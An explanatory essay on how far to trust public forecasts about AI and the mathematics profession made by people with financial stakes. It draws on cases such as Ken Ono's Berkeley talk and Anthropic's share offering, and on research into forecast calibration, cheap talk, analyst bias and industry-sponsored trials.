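# How far to trust public forecasts about AI from people with a financial stake

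## The forecasts, the people who make them and what they stand to gain

Public forecasts about AI cover what AI systems will be able to do and what will happen to the people who now do that work. Many of the most confident forecasts come from people with a stake. A stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses depending on whether others believe the forecast, such as shares, funding, a salary, an audience or a professional position. Insiders, who work for, founded or invest in a company that builds or sells AI, have the most visible stakes. Outsiders have no such tie but may have other stakes, such as a professor's interest in the survival of professorships.

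The number theorist Ken Ono left academia for Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI for mathematics. On 10 September 2026 he gave a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, to some 150 students, postdocs and professors. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Ono warned the students that the profession they were about to enter "might not even exist", or would be "very different" from the one they had expected, and that they needed to brace themselves. Jordana Cepelewicz, who attended the talk, described it in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

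Ono's audience was angry. People whispered and exchanged glances, and he could not finish a slide without more questions. "I'm not entirely sure what our takeaway is supposed to be," one student told him. When Ono said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid the future the students had in mind, another asked, hands trembling, what his very best was. The user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted that exchange on Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians, and asked how Ono had replied, because the essay doesn't include his answer.

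To judge the remark, a listener would have needed to know what Ono owns, what Axiom sells, whether he held the view before he had the job, and exactly what he was predicting.

In a late April interview with Physics Today, *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* (2026), Ono said that he has shares in Axiom and a salary similar to his old one at the University of Virginia. The first version had him saying that he held no equity, and the magazine corrected it on 1 May after he clarified the point. For two days, readers who checked for a stake got the wrong answer, though this need not imply bad faith. Ono has also kept his ties to the university. Khanh Linh (2026), in *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*, quotes his announcement, in which he described the move as leave and wrote, "This isn't a goodbye to UVA."

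Axiom's software takes an informal proof, rewrites it in Lean (a language in which a computer can check every step) and tests whether it is correct. According to Physics Today, the larger market may be checking computer code written by AI. Forecasts that frighten graduate students don't directly sell any of this, so any gain would come from investors. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports that the AI industry sees success in mathematics as the way to persuade investors that it is on the path to superintelligence. Math Inc, another startup in the field, has the slogan "Solve math, solve everything." A company in that business is worth more if people think machines are taking over mathematics.

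Ono's earlier statements complicate the suspicion. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* reports him saying in 2025, before he joined Axiom, that language models outperformed most of the best graduate students "in some ways". So he thought highly of the technology before he had the shares. His view of the profession was milder then, and it was still mild in the April 2026 interview, when he was already on Axiom's payroll and said he had come to see that "this is not the end of mathematics". The stake alone therefore cannot explain why he sounded so much darker in September. The more obvious cause is that AI systems settled one old conjecture after another that summer, although those results may well have changed what his shares were worth.

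### Capability forecasts and profession forecasts

A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do, for example prove a famous conjecture. A profession forecast is about how many people will do a kind of work, what they will earn and what their role will be.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a claim about capability after the September announcement. Quanta Magazine quotes him as writing that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". The claim is sweeping, but one can test it by looking at where new theorems come from. It does not address how many mathematicians a university will employ in 2035.

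Ono started from the same events but reached a different conclusion, warning that the profession might cease to exist because AI can now prove hard theorems. That conclusion rests on four further assumptions, none of them about AI. It assumes that universities pay mathematicians mainly for theorems, that they would stop paying once theorems became cheap, that teaching, explaining and judging results would not be enough to preserve the posts, and that all this would happen within the career of a current student.

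People who accept the premise disagree about the rest. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, accept that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. But they argue that mathematicians will not become obsolete, and that the profession will turn away from priority and publication records towards understanding, judgment and communication. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, expresses the gap between the two kinds of claim in a subtitle, "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, called the future of the field "quite bright" in November, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026).

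People without shares in AI companies make gloomy forecasts too. Daniel Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he saw a chance of a world with no high-quality mathematics research, in which human expertise is "totally lost". In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, but still thinks that human understanding could deepen. He expects the bad outcome if academic institutions fail to adapt, and considers it plausibly the default. On this view, the profession's future depends at least as much on hiring committees and funders as on the models.

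Someone can be an excellent judge of AI systems and have no special insight into the future of mathematics departments. Ono is a better judge of departments than most insiders because he has supervised 35 doctoral students and spent years in a provost's office. An engineer at an AI company who makes the same forecast usually has no comparable experience.

### What insiders stand to gain

The largest sums are in shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing in November 2026 to sell stock to the public for the first time. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before such a sale, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Anthropic is selling about 801.4 million of them, and existing stockholders are selling the other 23.6 million. At $74, the middle of the range, Anthropic would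 receive roughly $59.3 billion and the stockholders $1.75 billion, before fees.

The price range of $70 to $78 amounts to a difference of $6.6 billion across the whole offering, and the final price depends on what buyers expect AI to do and to earn.

The stockholders who are selling may include early investors as well as staff, so the $1.75 billion does not measure what employees will cash in. A listing could still let some employees sell equity they have earned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, puts the company's most recent valuation, as of June, at $965 billion. At that valuation, one hundred-thousandth of the company would be worth $9.65 million. For someone with that stake, a change in how the public sees AI can matter more than several years' salary.

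Anthropic's seven co-founders have a stake in keeping control as well as in making money. A company they own will hold a single share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no claim on profits. Anthropic has also set up a trust that can elect a majority of the board. The filing describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", which suggests that Anthropic thinks financial interests can affect judgment.

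Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments of $895.4 billion for computing. At the third-quarter rate, that is about thirteen years of revenue. The commitments make sense only if demand keeps growing very fast, so they depend on a forecast about AI coming true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. When somebody at such a company predicts that AI will soon do AI research, they are also describing the plan that investors are funding.

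Startups depend on belief more immediately, because they must raise money before they have much to sell. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) reports that Axiom raised $64 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 it announced another $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, which includes the new cash and is more than five times the October figure. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's competitor Harmonic reached a valuation of $1.45 billion in January, in a $120 million round that the chipmaker Nvidia joined.

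The investment firm Menlo Ventures led Axiom's March round and took a seat on the board. It had also invested in the October round, so the higher price in March raised the paper value of shares it already owned. In its announcement, Menlo predicted that "hallucinations and unsafe code from AI are not going away." The firm argues that the fault lies in the architecture of language models and that the next generation will not fix it, and Axiom sells the remedy. A financial stake favours whatever claims make the insider's own product look necessary, which in this case are doubts about other companies' AI rather than grand claims about the technology.

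Writers, speakers and publishers earn money from attention. Securities filings don't list what a newsletter earns from subscribers or what a conference pays for a keynote, so readers can usually only guess the size of this stake, though the stake itself is easy enough to spot. Howlett writes frankly about what AI companies want from mathematics, but the article's headline includes the word "apocalypse", and a request to subscribe interrupts the text after the third paragraph.

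### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecaster's financial stake is a reason for caution, but it does not show whether the forecast is any good. To judge that, readers need a forecast that events can contradict, with a deadline, a threshold for deciding whether the predicted event happened, and a probability.

Ono's sentence has none of these. "Might" could mean a chance of 2% or of 60%. The date is vague, somewhere around graduation and after. The threshold is the weakest part, because a profession that is merely "very different" also counts, and after the summer of 2026 hardly anyone doubted that mathematics would be different. He was warning young people, so perhaps nobody should hold him to the standards of a forecast, but then nobody can later credit him with having been right either. The line that Quanta Magazine placed under the essay's title, "If we don't adapt, there's just no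 more math in 50 years", has a clearer date. But people could argue forever about whether its condition was met, and no one can settle a bet on it before 2076.

A checkable version, with invented numbers, might be that there is a 30% chance American universities will advertise fewer than half as many tenure-track mathematics posts in 2031 as they did in 2025. If the number doesn't fall that far, the forecaster wasn't simply wrong, because the forecast gave that outcome a 70% chance. A single forecast shows little about how reliable a forecaster is, but many forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely do happen.

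The usual way to put a number on accuracy is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that someone makes ten forecasts, says 90% each time, and seven of the ten events happen. Each of the seven scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the other three scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is

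(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25.

This forecaster was right seven times out of ten but, because of overconfidence, scored 0.25, the same as a person who knew nothing and said 50% every time. Saying 70% each time would have lowered the score to 0.21.

The same arithmetic holds in general. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Funding rounds and subscriptions don't depend on Brier scores, and a founder who privately thinks 70% may lose nothing by saying 90% on stage.

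### Why a stake often comes with knowledge

The people with the most to gain often know the most about AI, and their stake and their knowledge can come from the same source.

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried ChatGPT on a question that had been open for 42 years, about whether a widely used optimisation method always settles on an answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the model kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps in them. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back. After about twelve hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result followed a few days later. Within months he had taken leave to join OpenAI. Ono also took his job after learning something about the models first-hand. By his own account he was "very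 skeptical" until a meeting in May 2025, where he found that a model could draw on the literature of his own fields.

People who work inside AI companies also see evidence that outsiders cannot. Some of the systems described in the same Quanta Magazine article, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, were not open to the public, and outside mathematicians could use them only by working with the company. A reader who ignored everyone with a stake would lose much of the best evidence on what the newest models can do.

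That advantage is clearest for capability forecasts. In the same article, published before the summer's results, none of the people Cepelewicz's magazine interviewed expected AI to replace mathematicians, including a vice president at Google DeepMind who had access to the models. Psychologists and economists had studied in other industries how far shares and a salary distort what people with inside knowledge say in public, long before anyone asked the same question about AI.

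## How a financial stake changes what a forecaster says

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a conference there is a 90% chance that AI will halve the number of mathematics jobs by 2036, while a person with all the evidence and nothing to gain would say 60%. The engineer's shares and job could have raised her forecast by those 30 points in at least four ways, and she isn't necessarily lying.

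### Four routes from a stake to a forecast

In the simplest case, the forecaster exaggerates deliberately. The engineer privately believes 60% but says 90% because investors are in the room. This can be profitable even if the truth comes out later. *How Financial Markets Create Superstars* (Terovitis and Vladimirov, 2022) models firms whose high valuations attract employees, business partners and investors, who then improve the firms' prospects. A speculator with no good news about such a firm can profit from inflating its share price, and a venture capital investor can do the same with a private company. So an exaggeration about a startup may come partly true because people believed it. An outsider could catch the engineer by comparing what she says on stage with what she does when a mistake would hurt her, such as the odds at which she will bet or the hiring plan she signs, but outsiders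 rarely see either.

Motivated reasoning is sincere, but it drifts towards the conclusion the reasoner would like to be true. The engineer accepts test results that support her forecast and looks for flaws in those that don't. Each of these decisions may be defensible. By the end she believes the 90% figure and would say the same to a friend. Others can notice her double standard for evidence only by following her arguments over time.

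A forecaster's assurance that money has not swayed her is weak evidence. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, review medical studies in which doctors report that financial incentives do not influence them, although the influence is measurable. Disclosure is only a limited safeguard. The same review describes work by Cain and colleagues in which experts who had disclosed a conflict felt freer to exaggerate, while listeners discounted their claims too little and sometimes trusted them more. Disclosure was also rare in machine learning. Hagendorff and Meding searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Their keyword search could have missed statements worded differently, but not thousands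 of them. By comparison, 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company.

A workplace can also mislead someone who reasons well. Suppose the engineer's company runs ten tests of its model on research problems, and five go well. Colleagues pass around all five successes but only one of the failures. If she doesn't know that the other failures were left out, she will reasonably conclude from five successes in six that the model succeeds 83% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Some employers make such filtering a policy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) quotes an internal Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, under which the whole firm, including its research department, would "not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". At such a firm, employees without shares would make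 the same mistakes as those with them, and would still be misled after they left. The filtering can also work the other way, since an engineer who watches models fail all day knows of failures that her company never announces.

Career rewards can also change what a forecaster says. A forecast of 90% may get an engineer invited to give a keynote, while 60% gets her nothing. Such a forecaster would probably be more extreme than her peers, in whichever direction the audience likes, and say little about her old forecasts that failed. But careers do not always reward boldness. Guedj and Bouchaud, in *Experts' earning forecasts*, studied analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 1987 to 2004. The forecasts were on average 60% too high a year ahead and still 10% too high a month ahead. For the year ahead, assuming that last year's earnings would repeat did slightly better. Yet the analysts agreed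 closely with one another, and their typical error was three to ten times as large as the spread of their forecasts. Guedj and Bouchaud take this as strong evidence of herding and mention career motives as one possible cause, because an analyst risks less by being wrong when others are wrong too. At an AI company where everyone expects enormous change within a few years, an employee can sound daring to the public while only agreeing with colleagues.

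The audience hears the same "90%" whether the engineer is lying, is swayed by her shares, took the job because she already believed in AI, or has good inside evidence. Proof that she believes her forecast would rule out only lying. If she became less confident after selling her shares, the shares might have been biasing her judgment, or she might have sold because she was already losing confidence. If all her colleagues agree with her, they may have good evidence that outsiders lack, or they may agree because people who already expected AI to change everything are more likely to have taken the job. The explanation matters in practice because a penalty for lying does nothing about sincere error, and a ban on employee shareholding would not change what employees learn inside the company.

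### What a listener can still learn

A listener who knows that the engineer has a stake can't correct for it by subtracting 30 points if the engineer can say anything without penalty and nobody can check the statement when it is made. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why no such correction works under these conditions.

In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of today's mathematics jobs that AI will eliminate, and every value is equally likely. Only the speaker knows the number. The listener wants to estimate it as accurately as possible, while the speaker wants the listener's estimate to exceed it by an amount b, which the listener knows. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the listener's estimate and the estimate that person wants.

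If b = 0.1, the speaker wants the listener to believe a number 0.1 higher than the truth. When the listener takes exact numbers at face value, a speaker who knows the truth is 0.5 will say 0.6. If the listener starts subtracting 0.1 from everything, the speaker will say 0.7. She can always add back whatever the listener subtracts, so exact numbers stop meaning anything.

Coarse messages can survive. Suppose there are two, "low" for truths below some cut-off t and "high" for truths above it. A listener who hears "low" does best to guess the middle of that range, t/2, and one who hears "high" does best to guess (1 + t)/2. A speaker whose truth lies exactly at the cut-off must find both guesses equally good, since otherwise speakers just to one side of it would switch messages. She wants an estimate of t + b, so t + b has to lie halfway between the two guesses:

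t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], and therefore t = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The listener guesses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A speaker who knows that the truth is 0.2 would like the listener to guess 0.3, a slight exaggeration. She says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

The unwelcome message, "low", is more precise because it places the truth within a range 0.3 wide, compared with 0.7 for "high". Together, the two messages still reduce the listener's average squared error by 63%, from 1/12 (about 0.083) with no message to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 (about 0.031).

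Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, who apply the model to a manager advising headquarters, give the general pattern: each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest range has length ℓ, then N ranges have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. That total has to equal 1 and ℓ has to be positive, so N messages can work only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.1, the speaker can convey at most two distinct messages, because two give 0.4, which satisfies the condition, while three give 1.2, which is too high. Even with b = 0.01, she can convey at most seven. Once b reaches 0.25, nothing she says carries any information. These are upper limits, because there is also an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker therefore says anything.

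An insider therefore deserves more attention when admitting that AI will fall short than when promising that it will succeed, provided the listener has judged the direction of the insider's bias correctly. That direction is easy to misjudge. Ken Ono's remark in April that mathematics was not ending sounds like an admission against his interest as a shareholder in Axiom. But Axiom also needs to recruit mathematicians and stay on good terms with them, and they would welcome that remark.

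Some founders may want the listener's estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth. In a model with a single quantity, the listener then learns nothing from what such a founder says. *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) explains an exception from later work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, and a buyer will buy at most one of them. The seller would praise both regardless of quality, so the buyer learns nothing from her praise. But she has no reason to lie about which is better, and if she reports that honestly, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, investors who learn nothing from a founder's general enthusiasm may still learn something from the founder's view on whether AI is better at algebra than at geometry.

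### When exaggeration has a cost

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker addresses the listener only once. Real forecasters speak repeatedly, and a reputation for exaggerating can lose them their next audience. How strongly this restrains them depends on how quickly anyone can detect the exaggeration. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, study insiders whose private information is good but imperfect. Since an honest insider will sometimes be wrong, the public cannot tell an honest mistake from a distortion, and an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". AI forecasts fit this description well, because a single miss shows little about whether someone who said 90% was honest, and nobody can check a forecast about 2036 for ten years.

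The model also assumes that the listener knows b. In practice listeners have to guess at it, and their uncertainty makes honest speakers less credible. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, find that if investors are at all unsure of an analyst's incentives, the analyst cannot fully convey what they know. Under certain conditions, an analyst with nothing to gain can credibly deliver bad news but never good news. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, tested a similar prediction on a large set of earnings forecasts and found that investors react more to bad news than to good, especially when they have more reason to suspect the analyst. An AI researcher with no stake who has concluded from the evidence that machines will outdo mathematicians is in the same position as the honest analyst with good news.

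Speakers can't lie freely about claims that listeners can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from situations where speakers can lie freely to those where they can withhold facts but not invent them. A computer-checked proof in Lean belongs at the second end, because a company that publishes one may be hiding a hundred failures but cannot fake the success. A forecast about the number of mathematics posts in 2036 is close to the first end, even when the same person makes both claims in the same talk.

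US securities law also discourages overstated forecasts, but only weakly. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue over a forecast that turned out wrong will generally lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what might go differently. Even without those warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. They therefore have a remedy for some deliberate overstatement but not for sincere over-optimism, whether it comes from motivated reasoning or a one-sided workplace.

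This protection covers companies that already file regular reports with the securities regulator, and people who speak on their behalf. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the regulator can still act. It excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its first share sale, and it does not cover private startups such as Axiom. These companies must still obey the ordinary rules against fraud, which also apply to sales of private shares. But those rules concern statements that matter to people buying or selling securities, and courts usually dismiss vague enthusiasm as something no reasonable investor would rely on. Securities law will hardly ever apply to an engineer who tells graduate students that their profession may disappear, because she is not selling them shares.

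### Measured bias among stock analysts and in drug research

Analysts at investment banks, like AI insiders, often get their financial stake and their knowledge from the same source. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the lead underwriter investigates the company, sets the price and sells the shares. The bank's own analysts then tell investors whether to buy. These analysts may know the company better than anyone else, but they also have reason to flatter it. According to Michaely and Womack, analysts who helped bring in such business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not.

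Michaely and Womack examined 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the first year after the companies went public, analysts issued 214 new "buy" recommendations on them, 112 from the lead underwriter and 102 from other brokers. If the underwriters' superior knowledge mattered most, their picks should have done better than the other brokers' picks. The returns below are averages relative to companies of similar size.

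| | Lead underwriter's picks | Other brokers' picks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year after it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the underwriters' picks were 18.4 percentage points behind. Adjusting for company size, timing and industry reduced the gap to 15.5 points. The underwriters also tended to recommend shares whose price had been falling, which is when a client most needs a favorable recommendation. Only three of the 360 recommendations of all types were to sell, and none of those came from a lead underwriter.

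A difference in skill does not explain the result. For 12 of 14 large brokers, the recommended companies they had not underwritten did better than the ones they had. If the underwriting relationship made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about once in 155 times. The sample is small and covers two years of a volatile market, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

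Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice, but not by enough. The underwriters' recommendations still raised prices, though by less than the others did, a difference that could be chance. Buyers lost out over the following year. These investors were fooled on average, which never happens to the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, who only loses detail.

Hefei Wang, a finance researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, later found that analysts with and without a banking relationship differed only in how they used the top category, "Strong Buy", and that the underwriters' picks did worse the more uncertain the company's prospects were. These findings suggest that distortion is worst when claims are strongest and uncertainty is highest, which is a concern for forecasts about AI, where superlatives are common and uncertainty is high. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in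 *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, add that analysts may also feel pressure from potential clients. An academic who hopes for a job or a grant from an AI company is in much the same position, even without shares to declare.

*Conflict or Credibility* disputes that the conflict did harm. It argues that companies had good news they could not safely put in a prospectus because of legal liability, and that analysts with a conflict were a credible way to get it out. The one-year returns are hard to reconcile with this, at least for 1990 and 1991, because the shares should have held their gains if the underwriters had been passing on real good news.

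Even in this unusually clean case, Michaely and Womack could not establish what caused the bias. The analysts may have been pleasing clients. They may also have sincerely overrated companies after working with them for months, or the companies may have picked the banks that already admired them most. Michaely and Womack surveyed 31 finance professionals, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 blamed the strategic conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking and had no obvious reason to say so. But the questionnaire offered only two answers, the conflict of interest or the selection of admiring banks. It left out the possibility that working with a company had led analysts to sincerely overrate it.

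The evidence from medicine covers far more research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. There was too little evidence to show whether the two groups differed on side effects.

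The usual checks for sloppy methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how the question is framed and how the study is designed. For instance, a company might run an impeccable trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor. Sponsors may also prefer to fund trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, which would produce part of the gap without any dishonesty. In the university's announcement, the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the findings "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems to be an overstatement, since the review itself rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for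 results and low for conclusions.

Sponsored trials closely resemble the tests that AI companies run on their own models, where the company chooses the problems, the comparison and when to publish. They are less like predictions about a profession, because those predictions involve no trial protocol or patients.

The analysts are the closer comparison to AI forecasters, because they also gave opinions about the future. But they made hundreds of similar forecasts that could be checked after a year, and compared with those of analysts who had the same training, covered the same companies and had no banking tie. AI forecasting has few repeated forecasts, long deadlines and no comparison group with equal access. The studies of analysts and drug trials give reason to expect that a stake pushes forecasts in the profitable direction, even when the forecaster is well informed, but they don't show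 how much to adjust an AI insider's forecast.

### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario from 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI that speeds up AI research. It has two endings, a disaster and a more hopeful one. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, joined OpenAI in 2022 and became known for refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company after he left.

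A critic argued online that the scenario works as propaganda for OpenAI, but did not claim that anyone had paid for it or was lying. In the critic's view, Kokotajlo had spent years among people who thought of AI as a race and asked how OpenAI could win it, and he could no longer think about AI in any other way. This explanation relies almost entirely on the influence of the workplace. As evidence, the critic pointed out that the scenario adopts the answer most valuable to OpenAI on nearly every open question the forecast depends on. Those questions are whether the standard tests of AI measure real ability, whether the trends in test results will continue, and whether a model that masters the tests would speed up research.

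Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected strongly. He wrote that most of the authors had never worked at OpenAI or any similar company, and that Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views for years before joining OpenAI. Kokotajlo had also been willing to give up equity worth millions of dollars to keep his freedom to speak.

Most of the authors never worked at OpenAI, so employment there can't explain their views, though it could explain the lead author's. The critic replied that OpenAI sets the agenda for the whole field, so more people outside the company than inside it may have accepted its story. That may be true, but if people can absorb OpenAI's outlook without ever working there, we have nobody to compare them with, and the charge means little more than that they agree with OpenAI.

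Kokotajlo's earlier views are better evidence, because a job cannot cause opinions that came before it. The critic conceded that Kokotajlo already knew the general idea of self-improving AI, but doubted that he had held such specific views about the technology and the business before 2022. One could check this by comparing his older writing with the scenario point by point. In the exchange, Nanda cited that writing and private conversations in general terms, and the critic offered only a judgment of what was likely.

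Kokotajlo was willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to be able to criticise OpenAI, so he is very unlikely to be lying to raise its share price, and he is probably less prone than most to wishful thinking about the company. The critic agreed, and gave little weight to the possibility that Kokotajlo still owned some stock or options. But the sacrifice does not show that the information he took in at OpenAI was balanced, since even someone who can't be bought may have read about far more successes than failures there.

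The critic's evidence is weaker than it looks because the open questions are connected, which makes a run of answers that suit OpenAI less of a coincidence. If the tests measure real ability, a model that masters them is more likely to speed up research. An answer can also be true even when it is profitable. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, gave wider ranges than a pitch to investors would be likely to need. Another participant pointed out that his median dates for an AI that codes better than any human ran from 2027 to 2030, depending on the method, with ranges that extended to 2039 or past 2050.

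The critic also admitted that the objections to the forecast would have been basically the same if Kokotajlo had never worked at OpenAI. If so, his time there adds little to the case against the forecast, and its critics have to challenge its assumptions one by one.

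## The interests of sceptics, mathematicians and people who warn of danger

Sceptics of AI forecasts have stakes too. On the day of Ken Ono's talk at Berkeley, mathematicians published the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which asked Caltech students to call off a contest in which teams would use AI on unsolved problems. The signatories wrote that the claim that AI can solve conjectures faster than people "appears both motivated and empirically dubious".

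The signatories also had a motive, and they stated it openly. They complained that AI results harm the careers of mathematicians who are proving the same theorems. Of the first 35 people to sign, 17 were doctoral students or postdocs, who don't yet have permanent posts. Peter Scholze, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, also signed. His job is secure, but a mathematician's standing also depends on theorems being hard to prove.

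The signatories' doubt about speed soon proved wrong. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. But the signatories also complained that AI companies publish results carelessly and leave mathematicians to check and explain them without pay. That complaint doesn't depend on AI being slow, and they may well have been right about it, even though they had the same stake in both claims.

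Company leaders can gain by reassuring people about AI. Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". There is some evidence that Zuckerberg had a motive. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to get "the impression that companies like Facebook would do the world harm". He may also have sincerely thought Musk was wrong.

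### Mathematicians with ties to AI companies

Many mathematicians are hard to class as insiders or outsiders. In spring 2025, thirty of them spent a weekend in Berkeley trying to stump o4-mini, an OpenAI model, with problems they had written. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, sponsored the meeting. Ono, then still at the University of Virginia, helped to lead it and told Scientific American that colleagues thought such models were "approaching mathematical genius". But the participants had a financial reason to hope the model would fail, since Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each problem it did not solve.

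People can also have a financial tie to an AI company without knowing it. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of test problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only around the time OpenAI announced a record score on them. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) covers the row that followed.

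In early August 2026, about 40 mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss the future of their field once AI became "robustly superhuman" at research. The phrase is Jacob Tsimerman's. He organised the meeting with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck and others, and was about to join the company himself. So the discussion began from a capability forecast that OpenAI gains from. Not all the guests were friendly to the industry. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), they included Bryna Kra, an organiser of the Leiden Declaration, in which more than 3,000 mathematicians called for responsible use of AI. The newspaper disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

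The meeting was off the record, as *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the professors and the company's staff disagreed or whether anyone changed their mind.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised the Caltech contest, the "Mathathon", $2 million in credits for using AI models, or $20,000 for each of 100 teams. On their web page, the organisers asked what role a mathematician has "when AI can solve conjectures faster", assuming the claim that the open letter disputed. The students may have believed it before they had sponsors. OpenAI withdrew on 10 September. In *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'*, McKay (2026) quotes the company's research lead, Dan Roberts, conceding that AI's progress in mathematics is "disruptive". Anthropic stayed on Caltech's list of supporters (Caltech, 2026), along with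 the US defence research agency DARPA and the venture capital firm 8VC.

Tsimerman's move caused the most anger. On 23 July 2026 he received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and a few hours later he announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. "What a dick move," one professor told Coda Story. At the same press conference, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), he said he did not think the profession would continue in its present form.

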